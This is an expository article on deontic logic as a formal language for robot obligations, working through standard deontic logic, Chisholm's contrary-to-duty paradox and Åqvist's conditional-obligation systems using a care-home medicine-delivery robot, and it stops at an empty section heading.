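# Deontic logics as formal languages for robot obligations and permissions

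## Obligation, permission and prohibition as operators in a robot's language

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what someone ought to do, may do and must not do. There are many deontic logics, each a formal language with symbols for "ought", "may" and "must not" and rules for inferring statements that use these symbols from one another. Philosophers and legal theorists developed these languages to study human morality and law. Since the mid-2000s, some AI researchers have proposed them for robots, hoping that a robot whose duties are stored as formulas can infer what it ought to do in a situation nobody listed in advance.

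A robot's norms differ from its mission. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives driving from one city to another as an example of a mission, and avoiding harm to pedestrians on the way as an example of a norm. Engineers can give a robot norms without any logic. A self-driving car can learn traffic rules from training data, or a designer can add an ethical guideline to the controller as one more cost. Shea-Blymyer objects that neither method leaves a clear way to reason about the norms afterwards, for example to find out whether two of them conflict or how changing one will affect the others. Engineers can answer such questions by inference if they have a norm base, which is the set of formulas or rules stating what a given robot must, may and must not do. Most of the difficulties of the subject arise in writing those formulas.

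### Formulas, proofs and possible worlds

A formula is a sentence in symbols. Letters stand for declarative sentences. Let d be "the robot delivers the resident's 8 o'clock medicine" and r be "the robot reports a missed dose". Then ¬d means that the robot does not deliver, d ∧ r means that it delivers and reports, d ∨ r means that it does at least one of the two, and d → ¬r means that if it delivers, it does not report. The arrow is weaker than the English "if", because logicians count d → ¬r as true whenever d is false, whether or not r is true. This convention causes a lot of trouble when formulas express duties. First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is", so that one formula can cover all the residents of a home.

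A proof is a finite series of steps from premises to a conclusion, each licensed by a stated rule. For example, the rule modus ponens gives ¬r from d and d → ¬r. Longer proofs often work by supposition. A robot might know that if it has delivered, the tray is empty, and see that the tray is not empty. It supposes that it has delivered. The tray would then be empty, which contradicts what it sees, so it concludes that it has not delivered. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) want robots to reason in this style, known as natural deduction, because human overseers must be able to follow the reasoning. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, whose proofs few people other than specialists can read.

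To show that a conclusion does not follow, one gives a countermodel, a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, ¬d → r does not follow from d → ¬r, and a countermodel is a morning when the robot neither delivers nor reports.

A modal operator is a symbol that goes in front of a sentence and makes a new sentence about how, or in what sense, the old one holds. The standard examples are □d, "necessarily the robot delivers", and ◇d, "possibly the robot delivers". Negation also goes in front of a sentence, but knowing whether d is true is enough to tell whether ¬d is true, and not always enough to tell whether □d is. Logicians therefore explain □ and ◇ through possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every plain sentence is either true or false. In one world the robot delivers at eight, while in another the lift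 breaks down and it does not. □d is true if d holds in every world that is possible relative to ours, and ◇d is true if d holds in at least one of them.

### The operators O, P and F

A deontic operator turns a statement into one about duty. O d reads "it is obligatory that d", P d "it is permitted that d" and F d "it is forbidden that d". Textbooks usually take O as basic and define the other two from it:

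- F p means O ¬p. To forbid a report is to make its absence obligatory.
- P p means ¬O ¬p. A report is permitted if there is no obligation not to make it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme as far back as the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Any of the operators can serve as the starting point for defining the others. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright began with permission in *Deontic Logic*, the 1951 paper that established the modern subject. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. He called an act indifferent if both the act and its omission are permitted, as with smoking in a smoking compartment.

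These operators, too, can be interpreted using possible worlds. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory in our world holds there. O p is true when p holds in all acceptable worlds, P p when p holds in some of them, and F p when p holds in none.

The definition of P rules out conflicts of duty if we also accept the seemingly obvious principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted, O p → P p. Substituting the definition of P into that formula gives O p → ¬O ¬p, which means that nobody is ever obliged both to do something and not to do it. If a norm base contains a nurse's instruction to wake a resident for her medicine and a daughter's instruction to let her sleep, most people would call that a dilemma, but the definition and the principle together make it a contradiction.

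Logicians have since questioned the definition of P in particular, because it treats the absence of a prohibition as a permission, whereas "permitted" often means that someone gave permission. In a later paper, *Deontic Logics*, von Wright listed the link between P and O as an axiom and noted that he had treated it as a definition in 1951. The change matters because one can reject an axiom and keep the rest of the vocabulary.

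A formula like O d can be used either to create a duty or to describe one. When the manager of a care home enters it in the norm base, the entry creates a duty. When a theorem prover later derives O r, the result only describes a duty that already follows from the entries. Hilpinen and McNamara, in their historical survey of deontic logic, call these the performative and the assertoric use, and argue that the sentence has the same content in both. This is convenient for an engineer, who can use one notation to give the robot its orders and to answer questions about them. But only the creation of a norm depends on authority, so a visitor who typed O d into the system would presumably create no duty.

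### The care-home robot

Consider a robot that brings residents their medicine. Its norm base contains three norms, and on one particular morning a fact joins them:

1. The robot ought to deliver the resident's 8 o'clock medicine (d).
2. If it delivers, it ought not to report a missed dose (¬r).
3. If it does not deliver, it ought to report a missed dose (r).
4. It does not deliver.

Both conditional norms serve a practical purpose. If the robot does not report a missed dose, the staff will not learn of it, and if it falsely reports one, a nurse may give the resident a second dose. The letters do not specify times, so d is either true or false for the whole morning.

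The pattern comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who in 1963 wrote of a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he does not go. Bringsjord and colleagues adapted it to a surgeon who ought to perform a life-saving operation and ought to announce it only if he will perform it. In all these versions the four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Anyone would plainly want the robot to conclude that it ought to report. The duty to report is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because another duty has been violated.

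In symbols, the first of the four sentences is O d and the last is ¬d, but "if it delivers, it ought not to report" could be either O(d → ¬r), with the whole conditional inside the operator, or d → O ¬r, with the condition outside. In the simplest deontic logic, the most natural choices produce a contradiction.

### Duties a robot can break

The principle □p → p is safe because whatever is necessarily true is true. The matching principle for obligation, O p → p, is false because people and machines sometimes fail to do what they ought. Von Wright concluded more generally that the fact that someone did or did not do an act implies nothing about whether it was obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

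Norms differ from the constraints that robot engineers ordinarily use because norms can be violated. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and it discards any plan that fails a hard constraint. Shea-Blymyer shows the problem with writing a norm as a hard constraint. Translating "the car should stop at the stop sign" as "in all accessible worlds, the car stops" means that there is no accessible world in which the car does not stop, so nothing could count as a violation. But a real car might not stop, because its brakes fail or because stopping is sometimes more dangerous.

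One remedy is to let the planner break norms for a penalty. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, contrast "regimentation", which forces an agent to comply, with enforcement, which lets it violate a norm and bear the consequence. In their example, a software agent plans earthquake relief. Running a hospital earns 25 units and setting up a survivors' camp earns 18. Building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock carries a penalty of 5, and failing to stop water distribution for 2 time units after detecting poison carries a penalty of 10. The agent picks the plan with the highest total. A plan that gained the camp by breaking the shelter rule would still total 13, so the agent would prefer it to doing nothing.

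Numerical penalties can handle the decision whether to break a norm, but they are much less useful for deciding what to do afterwards. Suppose the care-home robot receives a 10-unit penalty for missing a dose. Once it has missed the dose, every remaining plan carries the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favour plans that include reporting the miss. An engineer could solve this small case by adding a second penalty for failing to report after failing to deliver, but the condition on that penalty is the contrary-to-duty obligation, written by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a study of agents that learn from rewards and penalties, describes these obligations as a worse problem for its method than conflicts between norms.

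One also cannot combine the two duties into the single constraint d ∨ r, "deliver or report", because a robot that left the medicine in the cupboard every morning and then filed a report would satisfy it. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, warn against a similar shortcut, in which the programmer treats the second-best course as a permitted exception to the original duty. The original duty then partly vanishes, when it should stay in force as the duty the agent violated. After a failure, a robot needs to be able to derive that it ought to report, while O d still holds.

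### Between perception and action

A deontic logic works on sentences, but a robot's cameras and joint sensors produce numbers, so one component first turns the sensor readings into facts such as ¬d. A reasoner then combines these facts with the norm base to derive verdicts such as O r, and the component that selects actions uses the verdicts to exclude or rank options.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built such a system for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a coloured sign permits entry. A learned model predicts from camera images where each push will leave the cube. Small trained read-outs extract the cube's position from the prediction and identify the sign's colour, and a rule engine derives what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

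The researchers compared three ways of using the verdicts, with 400 runs for each. A planner that ignored them got the cube to its goal in 99.8% of runs and kept it wholly out of the centre in 11.3%. The figures were 95.8% and 44.8% for a planner that penalised each violation as much as half a cell of lost progress, and 66.2% and 65.5% for one that discarded every push it predicted to be illegal.

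Even with the norm installed as a hard constraint, the cube strayed into the centre in about a third of the runs. The constraint applies to the planner's predictions, which are sometimes wrong. This seems a good reason to include duties that apply after a violation, even in a robot designed never to commit one. Waldner and colleagues included such a duty, requiring the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it failed to keep it out. With the planner that discarded illegal pushes, this duty arose 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre, and the duty was validly inferred from false information about its position.

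Errors of this sort depend partly on how a system determines that a norm has been violated. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines violation in terms of the agent's knowledge base, its stock of facts. An obligation O p is violated if the condition that triggers it follows from the knowledge base and p does not. A prohibition F p is violated if p does follow. Missing information therefore counts as a breach of an obligation and as compliance with a prohibition. If the care-home robot's delivery log failed, the robot would count as having missed a dose that the resident had in fact swallowed, and it would then send the false report.

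### From von Wright to robots

Comparisons between duty and necessity go back at least to the tenth century in Islamic thought, and Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of duty in 1926, but the modern field dates from von Wright's paper of 1951. He credited the word "deontic" to the philosopher C. D. Broad. His operators applied to names of acts, such as theft or smoking, so a formula that joined a plain fact to a duty, such as ¬d → O r, would have been ungrammatical. Soon afterwards, according to Hilpinen and McNamara, logicians applied the operators to whole sentences instead, which removed that restriction and led to standard deontic logic. Computer scientists took up the operators for software before anyone proposed them for robots. In *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003) describe AGENT-0 and IMPACT, two working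 languages for programming agents that draw on deontic logic. In autumn 2005 the AI research association AAAI (2005) held a symposium on machine ethics that included a paper called *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, where "mechanized" means that a computer constructs or checks the proofs. The following year Bringsjord and colleagues developed the idea into a general proposal that robots should perform only those actions a prover can show to be permissible under a code chosen by humans. They acknowledged that its main gap was the lack of any account of what a robot should do once a human or machine had already broken a duty, and they were still trying to mechanise logics that could handle Chisholm's example.

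## Standard deontic logic and where it breaks down

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, adds one operator, two axioms and one rule to propositional logic. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) call it "unusually simple and elegant" in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. Logicians designed many of the later logics to avoid particular wrong answers that SDL gives, and most of those answers come from one or two steps in its proofs.

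### Axioms and rules

A theorem is a formula that one can prove from the axioms alone, without any premises about the world. SDL has these axioms and rules:

- **Tautologies.** Every formula that is true whatever its letters stand for is an axiom, for example d ∨ ¬d.
- **K, the distribution axiom:** O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If "p → q" ought to hold and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
- **D, the consistency axiom:** O p → ¬O ¬p. If p ought to hold, its opposite is not obligatory.
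- **Modus ponens.** From p and p → q, infer q.
- **Necessitation.** If p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem.

Necessitation applies only to theorems. As Bringsjord and colleagues point out, it does not allow a step from p to O p just because p is true. If the care-home robot has spilled the medicine, it doesn't follow that the robot ought to have done so. The rule does make O(d ∨ ¬d) a theorem, which gives the robot a pointless duty to deliver or not deliver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few logicians defend the rule on its merits. They keep it because it places SDL among the normal modal logics, a well-studied family in which SDL is called KD.

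Necessitation and K together yield a rule that logicians often call inheritance: if p → q is a theorem, then so is O p → O q. Necessitation turns p → q into O(p → q), and K turns that into O p → O q. A robot needs some such rule because, if it ought to bring the medicine and a glass of water, it should be able to infer that it ought to bring the medicine. SDL also allows the reverse step, called aggregation, from O p and O q to O(p ∧ q).

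### Ideal worlds

The semantics makes precise the idea of acceptable worlds, which logicians often call ideal worlds. A model consists of a set of possible worlds and a relation that links each world to the worlds that are ideal relative to it. O d is true at a world if d is true at every world it is linked to. A world need not be linked to itself, so O d can be true on a morning when the robot does not deliver.

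Standard deontic logic also requires every world to have at least one ideal world, which makes axiom D valid. Suppose O p is true. Then p is true in every ideal world, and there is at least one. If O ¬p were also true, ¬p would hold in that same world, which is impossible. Without this condition, a world might have no ideal worlds. Every sentence would then be trivially "true in all ideal worlds", so everything would be obligatory there.

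Hilpinen and McNamara describe another way to build SDL, which ranks worlds from better to worse, assumes there is always a top rank, and counts the top-ranked worlds as ideal. SDL does not use the rest of the ranking, so it cannot rank a morning when the robot misses a dose and reports it above one when it misses a dose and hides the fact, since both fall short of the ideal.

### Ross's paradox

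Suppose the robot also carries the post. Let l be "the robot delivers the letter" and b "the robot burns the letter".

1. O l (premise)
2. l → (l ∨ b) (tautology)
3. O l → O(l ∨ b) (from 2, by inheritance)
4. O(l ∨ b) (from 1 and 3, by modus ponens)

In standard deontic logic, if a robot ought to deliver a letter, it follows that the robot ought to deliver it or burn it. The robot could apparently fulfil this derived obligation by burning the letter. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised the problem in 1941, using the command to post a letter.

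In the semantics nothing has gone wrong. The letter arrives in every ideal world, so in every ideal world it is true that the letter arrives or burns. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians typically put the oddity down to the English word "or", which suggests a choice where the symbol ∨ does not. (The same suggestion causes more trouble with "may", a problem about permission known as free choice.)

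This defence seems right to me only if the robot tests each action against its whole norm base, which an engineer can check. Such a robot will not burn the letter, because O l stays in force alongside O(l ∨ b) and burning the letter still breaks a duty. But a robot that worked through derived obligations one at a time, looking for the easiest way to fulfil each, might well burn it.

Inheritance has another odd result, which is harder to attribute to the meaning of a single word. Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 concerns a duty to help a man who has been robbed. In the care home, the robot ought to help the resident who has fallen. If we write this as O(h ∧ f), with h for helping and f for the fall, inheritance gives O f, which means she ought to have fallen. An engineer can avoid this by writing f → O h, which keeps the fall outside the operator.

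Danielsson (2008) observes in *Alf Ross igen* that not much of von Wright's 1951 logic would remain without inheritance, the principle behind Ross's inference.

### When two duties conflict

Let w be "the robot wakes the resident". The obligation from the nurse, O w, and the one from the daughter, O ¬w, contradict each other in SDL because, by axiom D, O w implies ¬O ¬w.

The contradiction affects more than the question of waking her, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. For any sentence x, we can infer "O ¬w or x" from O ¬w, because the first half is true. But we also have ¬O ¬w, which rules out the first half, so x follows. The sentence x could be "the robot may burn the letter" or "the resident has taken her medicine". Even if only one pair among hundreds of norms conflicts, a robot that acts only after proving an action permissible could prove every action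 permissible, and every action forbidden too.

Dropping axiom D would let both instructions stand, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why this achieves little. The formula w → (¬w → x) is a tautology, so inheritance and K give O w → (O ¬w → O x). Without D, the conflict no longer implies false facts about the resident's medicine, but it still makes every action both obligatory and forbidden.

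Some logics limit what follows from conflicting obligations by restricting inheritance instead. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, discuss a group of these due to the logician Lou Goble. Goble's logics come close to SDL's deductive power only if the user adds certain statements to the premises. Strasser and colleagues devised stronger versions that don't require the user to do this.

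Many conflicts are less direct. Suppose the medicine is due when another resident falls at the far end of the building, and the robot has time for only one of them. Its norm base contains O d and O h, and the facts include ¬(d ∧ h). These are consistent in SDL, and they imply O(d ∧ h), a duty to do both, because in an ideal world there would be time for both. If the engineer instead enters ¬(d ∧ h) as an axiom, on the grounds that a robot cannot be in two places at once, necessitation makes it obligatory and the norm base becomes inconsistent. Most people would want the robot to go to the fallen resident. SDL cannot give this answer in either case because it cannot express that one duty outweighs another.

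### Chisholm's paradox in the care home

The contrary-to-duty problem can arise even when only one person's wishes are involved. The natural way to formalize the care-home norms follows the wording of Chisholm's original example, with one conditional inside the obligation operator and the other outside. The first four lines are the premises.

1. O d (the robot ought to deliver)
2. O(d → ¬r) (it ought to be that if it delivers, it does not report a missed dose)
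3. ¬d → O r (if it does not deliver, it ought to report)
4. ¬d (it does not deliver)
5. O d → O ¬r (from 2, by K)
6. O ¬r (from 1 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. O r (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
8. ¬O ¬r (from 7, by D)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Lines 1 and 2 imply that the robot delivers and does not report in every ideal world, while lines 3 and 4 imply that it reports in every ideal world. No world can meet both requirements, but SDL assumes that at least one ideal world exists.

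The first three lines, strangely, already imply that the robot has delivered the medicine. They give O ¬r, and by D that rules out O r. But if the robot had failed to deliver, line 3 would make O r true, so it must have delivered. A prover could thus derive from the norms alone, without any sensor data, that the resident has her medicine. The contradiction appears only when a sensor reports that the robot has not delivered it.

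The English sentences seem consistent, so we might suspect that we have translated them badly into logic. Each of the two conditionals can go inside or outside the operator, which gives four combinations.

| If it delivers, no report | If it does not deliver, report | Verdict after a missed dose | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(d → ¬r) | ¬d → O r | O r and O ¬r | The set is inconsistent |
| O(d → ¬r) | O(¬d → r) | O ¬r | The duty to report follows from O d |
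| d → O ¬r | ¬d → O r | O r | The duty not to report follows from ¬d |
| d → O ¬r | O(¬d → r) | None | Both conditionals are redundant |

Putting both conditionals inside the scope of O leads a robot that has missed the dose to conclude, wrongly, that it ought not to report the miss. The manager's instruction about missed doses, O(¬d → r), does not prevent this, because it already follows from O d and so adds nothing to the norm base. The robot delivers in every ideal world, so "if it does not deliver, it reports" is trivially true there, as is "if it does not deliver, it sets off the fire alarm".

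Putting both outside correctly gives O r. But d → O ¬r now follows from the mere fact that the robot did not deliver, and so does d → O r. If a nurse asks what the robot ought to have done had it delivered, the formulas support both making the report and not making it. Aggregation also combines O d and O r into O(d ∧ r), so the robot ought to deliver the medicine and report that it has not, which makes a false report part of the supposedly ideal morning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the "pragmatic oddity" and illustrates it with someone who ought to keep a promise and also apologise for breaking it.

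Pigozzi and van der Torre show that adding a necessity operator at least restores independence, as in □(d → O ¬r) and □(¬d → O r). These formulas cover all worlds, so ¬d in our world no longer makes the first one trivially true, but the oddity remains. Hilpinen and McNamara find it plausible that duties ought to be fulfilled (O(O p → p)). SDL does not contain this principle, and adding it makes the set inconsistent again. The robot delivers in every ideal world, so O ¬r is true there. The new principle then implies that it does not report there, but O r requires that it does.

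Another proposal uses separate operators, O₁ for primary duties and O₂ for secondary ones, since O₁ ¬r and O₂ r do not contradict each other. But a care home might also want the robot to ring the call bell if it can neither deliver nor send the report, which would need a third operator, O₃. Pigozzi and van der Torre add that whether a duty is secondary can depend on the rest of the norm base. For example, without the duty to deliver, the duty to report would be primary.

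### Waking the resident gently

A variant that Forrester published in 1984, about a man who ought not to kill but ought to kill gently if he kills, shows that even the version with both conditionals outside the O operator is unsafe. A designer might otherwise settle for that version on the grounds that the robot can no longer deliver the dose, so O r is the conclusion that matters and nobody need act on O(d ∧ r).

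Suppose the robot ought not to wake the resident (w) at night, but if it does wake her, it ought to wake her gently (g). One night it wakes her. The premises are O ¬w, w → O g and w, and the last two give O g. Waking her gently is still waking her, so if the robot's logic includes g → w as a theorem, inheritance takes O g to O w, which contradicts O ¬w.

Shea-Blymyer presents the same difficulty with a holiday cottage that must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. The contradiction comes from inheritance. A white fence is a fence, so an obligation to have a white fence implies an obligation to have a fence. Shea-Blymyer attributes the contradiction to necessitation, as though the fence's existence made it obligatory, but necessitation applies only to theorems, and "there is a fence" is not a theorem.

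Many ordinary fallback duties have this form. They require a robot to do a forbidden thing in the least harmful way, so fulfilling them entails doing the forbidden thing. The same contradiction would arise for a robot that must not enter a room but must enter slowly if it does enter.

### How far the defence of SDL holds

SDL is attractive because it is simple and decidable, and because it gives the right answers as long as no duty is broken and no two duties conflict. Pigozzi and van der Torre add that it is easy to extend with operators for knowledge, time or action. SDL itself has no symbol for the agent who must act.

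The propositional version used here is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula follows from a norm base, but adding the full resources of first-order logic makes it undecidable. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) and *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) both describe a practical method that translates the norms into a description logic, a language for defining classes of things and the relations between them, and runs the theorem prover Hyper on the result. A background axiom states that every world has a corresponding ideal world. The test case is a thief who ought not to steal, ought to be punished if he steals, and ought not to be punished if he does not. Once the norm base includes the fact that he steals, Hyper can show that it is inconsistent.

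This is an advantage, but an engineer who checks only the norms will miss the problem, because the three care-home norms are consistent until ¬d is added. The engineer would have to repeat the check for each norm with its violation added, and when the check failed, SDL would have no better way to write the norm.

The claim about good mornings mostly holds. If we replace ¬d with d in the derivation, we can derive in SDL that the robot ought not to report a missed dose, which is correct. Ross's paradox and the Good Samaritan paradox still arise when nobody has broken a duty, but careful design and formulas can make them harmless.

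A robot's designer cannot guarantee that every obligation will be met, because even if the robot never failed, the people working with it would. For this reason, Bringsjord and colleagues put Chisholm's contradiction, which they derived in SDL from their surgery example, first among three open problems that threatened their own method. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that the same pattern, an obligation that applies when another is violated, recurs in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

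One could keep SDL and delete a duty as soon as the robot breaks it. Without O d, the remaining care-home formulas are consistent and imply O r. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, do something similar in answer set programming, a rule language whose programs describe acceptable combinations of facts. They write each duty as a constraint that stops applying once the duty is violated, and their program handles Chisholm's example without contradiction. But they use the same method for exceptions, such as when asparagus is served and a rule against eating with one's fingers lapses. In the care home, a dose the robot missed would then look much like a dose the doctor had cancelled, and staff investigating the morning's events would need to tell the two apart.

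Logicians have not agreed on a replacement. Saint Croix and Thomason argue in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, almost everyone in the field accepts that a one-place O and the ordinary arrow cannot together express a contrary-to-duty obligation, and many have turned to a two-place operator that takes the condition and the duty together.

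## Conditional obligation and violated duties

The two-place operator O(q | p) reads "given p, it ought to be that q". Logicians call it conditional or dyadic obligation and treat it as basic instead of building it from O and the arrow. In 1969, Bengt Hansson gave it what became its usual meaning. He took an idea from rational choice theory, ranking all the options and choosing the best of those still available, and applied it to possible worlds.

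### The best of the remaining worlds

A preference model is a set of possible worlds with a relation "better than" between them. A world is a best p-world if p holds in it and in no better world. O(q | p) is true if q holds in every best p-world. The unconditional O q is the special case in which the condition is a tautology, so it is true if q holds in all the best worlds.

For the care-home robot there are four possible mornings, which we can rank as follows.

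| Rank | World | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d ∧ ¬r | Delivers the medicine and reports nothing |
| 2 | ¬d ∧ r | Misses the dose and reports it |
| 3 | d ∧ r | Delivers the medicine and falsely reports a missed dose |
| 4 | ¬d ∧ ¬r | Misses the dose and does not report it |

The robot delivers in the top world, so O d is true. Of the two worlds where it delivers, the better one contains no report, so O(¬r | d) is true. Of the two where it does not deliver, the better one contains a report, so O(r | ¬d) is true. The fact ¬d means that the actual morning is the second or the fourth, which does not change the ranking, so all four sentences are true together. They are also independent, since moving the second world to the top makes only O d false, moving the third to the top only O(¬r | d), and swapping the second and fourth only O(r | ¬d).

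The manager's three norms do not fix the whole ranking. Pigozzi and van der Torre, in their version of Chisholm's case, put the counterpart of d ∧ r second, but here it comes third because of the danger of a second dose. In the ranking above, O(¬d | r) is true, so a robot that had sent the report by mistake at five to eight ought to withhold the medicine. If the second and third worlds were swapped, it ought to deliver the medicine. An engineer who stores a ranking therefore has to decide how to order these two worlds.

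Ranking also handles the other fallback duties that caused trouble in standard deontic logic. If not waking the resident is best, waking her gently second and waking her roughly worst, then O ¬w and O(g | w) are both true. Inheritance still leads from O(g | w) to O(w | w), "given that it wakes her, it ought to wake her", but this is trivial and causes no contradiction. A duty to ring the call bell when the robot can neither deliver nor report can be added by splitting the fourth world into a better one with the bell and a worse one without, so no third operator is needed. If the robot can deliver the medicine or help a fallen resident but not both, ranking "both" first, "help only" second and "deliver only" third makes O(h | ¬(d ∧ h)) true, so it ought to help.

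### Åqvist's systems E, F and G

Lennart Åqvist turned Hansson's idea into a family of logics, which differ in what they require of the ranking. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, sets out the conditions for four of them:

- E requires nothing at all.
- F requires the ranking to be limited: if p holds in some world, there is at least one best p-world.
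- F+(CM), a later addition, requires "at least as good as" to be transitive, and requires every p-world either to be a best p-world or to have one above it.
- G also requires any two worlds to be comparable, with ties allowed.

F requires a best p-world for every possible condition p, much as standard deontic logic assumes an ideal world. Without a best p-world, everything is obligatory given p. *Analytic Proof Theory for Åqvist's System F* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti, Parent and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a best p-world can be missing. One is an endless series of worlds, each of which saves one more person from starvation than the last. The other is a cycle, which can arise when two authorities give orders and a world counts as better if it violates fewer of either one's orders. The nurse and the daughter would produce such a cycle, since waking the resident is better by the nurse's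 instruction and worse by the daughter's. In E, everything would then be obligatory. F excludes such models, so the two instructions contradict each other, as they do in standard deontic logic. The engineer could instead treat the two worlds as tied. Both would then be best and the robot would be permitted to do either, but neither instruction would be an obligation. Ranking worlds therefore does little to resolve a conflict between equally weighted duties, though it helps when their weights differ.

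The systems also differ in when a fact can be added to an obligation's condition. A robot that has missed a dose may also know that the radio is on, but O(r | ¬d) does not automatically imply O(r | ¬d ∧ radio on). In E and F, the second obligation never follows from the first merely because the radio is permitted to be on. In F+(CM), it follows if the radio ought to be on, given the missed dose. In G, it follows if the radio is permitted to be on, which is much more useful, although that permission must still be in the norm base or derivable from it.

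The freedom to reject such steps is what lets these logics represent exceptions. Suppose the doctor cancels the dose (c), so that O(¬d | c) holds alongside O d. The two are consistent, but they have an unwelcome consequence even in E:

1. O(¬d | c) (premise)
2. O(c → ¬d) (from 1, by an axiom of E)
3. O d (premise)
4. O ¬c (from 2 and 3, by the counterpart of axiom K)

It follows that the doctor ought not to cancel the dose. The robot delivers it in all the best worlds, so the doctor cannot have cancelled it in any of them. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, discuss a more general pattern under the name "forbidden conflict". The pattern suits their example of a guest who leaves her coffee machine on to have an excuse for leaving a party, but it does not suit a doctor doing her job. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, accept that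 E gives only a minimal account of exceptions and that a better one needs a second ranking of worlds by how normal they are. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) proposes a new ordering semantics to answer objections by the philosopher John Horty, who doubted that preference-based logics could model norms with exceptions.

### Two kinds of detachment

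Detachment means deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. In factual detachment, the second premise is a fact, so O r follows from O(r | ¬d) and ¬d. In deontic detachment, it is another obligation, so O ¬r follows from O(¬r | d) and O d. Each rule seems harmless on its own, but a logic that allows both without restriction derives O r and O ¬r from the care-home norms, which is Chisholm's contradiction again.

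Åqvist's systems allow only deontic detachment. As in the argument about the doctor, O(¬r | d) gives O(d → ¬r), which together with O d gives O ¬r. Factual detachment fails because O r is false in the ranking even on a morning when the robot has missed the dose. The plain O depends only on the top world, where the robot sends no report.

A robot that acted only on plain obligations would conclude, after missing the dose, that it ought to keep quiet. The same conclusion followed in standard deontic logic with both conditionals inside the operator. The norm base now contains the right norm, O(r | ¬d), as an independent premise, but the logic has no rule for deriving an instruction from it.

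If the logic dropped deontic detachment instead, the robot would lose its ability to plan. Suppose it ought to deliver the medicine and, if it delivers, ought to bring a glass of water. It should be able to work out before it sets off that it needs the water. Parent and van der Torre have proposed a compromise, aggregative deontic detachment, which derives the combined duty O(d ∧ ¬r) from O d and O(¬r | d), but not O ¬r by itself. Factual detachment can then derive O r without a direct conflict. But the logic also has to drop inheritance, which would derive O ¬r from the combined duty. Without inheritance, the robot can no longer split a duty to bring medicine and water into separate duties to bring each.

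### Facts that can no longer change

Hansson meant his conditions to be facts that are beyond repair, after which one has to "make the best out of the sad circumstances". Åqvist's systems can express this with □p, which Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent read as "p is settled". An axiom of E allows us to exchange two conditions if it is settled that they are equivalent. If ¬d is settled, it is equivalent to a tautology, so O(r | ¬d) is equivalent to the unconditional O r. E therefore allows factual detachment restricted to settled facts.

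The safer way to handle a violated duty is to leave the norm base unchanged and put the settled facts in the query. The robot queries what ought to hold given ¬d, acts on the answer r, and keeps O d on record as the duty it broke. Adding □¬d to the norm base does not work because whatever is settled is also obligatory in these systems, so □¬d implies O ¬d. In F this contradicts O d, and in E both can hold only if there are no best worlds and everything is obligatory.

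The robot must then know which facts are settled. At five past eight it may still be standing outside the resident's door with the medicine. If its software already counts the dose as missed for good, it will report the miss instead of knocking. Pigozzi and van der Torre make a similar distinction between a killing, which nobody can undo, and a forbidden fence, which the owner can take down. They object that some systems of this type no longer yield a duty to remove the fence once it is up.

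### Obligations with times

Another remedy is to attach a time to each obligation. At seven o'clock, the robot ought to deliver the dose at eight and ought not to report a miss. At nine, having missed the delivery, it ought to report the miss. These duties do not conflict because they hold at different times. This may be all an engineer needs for the care-home robot.

Other cases do not depend on time. Pigozzi and van der Torre repeat an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot in which there ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog and no sign if there is no dog, and there is a dog. The dog and the sign are there at the same time. A hospital robot could face the same pattern if it must not block a corridor but must keep its warning lamp on while blocking one. Timing also causes difficulty when the secondary duty comes first. The surgeon who has to announce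 an operation before performing it has not yet broken any duty when she announces it.

Parent and van der Torre compare two readings of a conditional obligation. On the temporal reading, "if the light is on, turn it off" concerns what should happen next. On the second reading, the condition is settled and may itself be a violation. They prefer the second reading because it can simulate the first, using separate letters for "the light is on now" and "the light is on at the next moment", whereas a logic of only future duties seems unable to represent every violation.

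### Norms as rules

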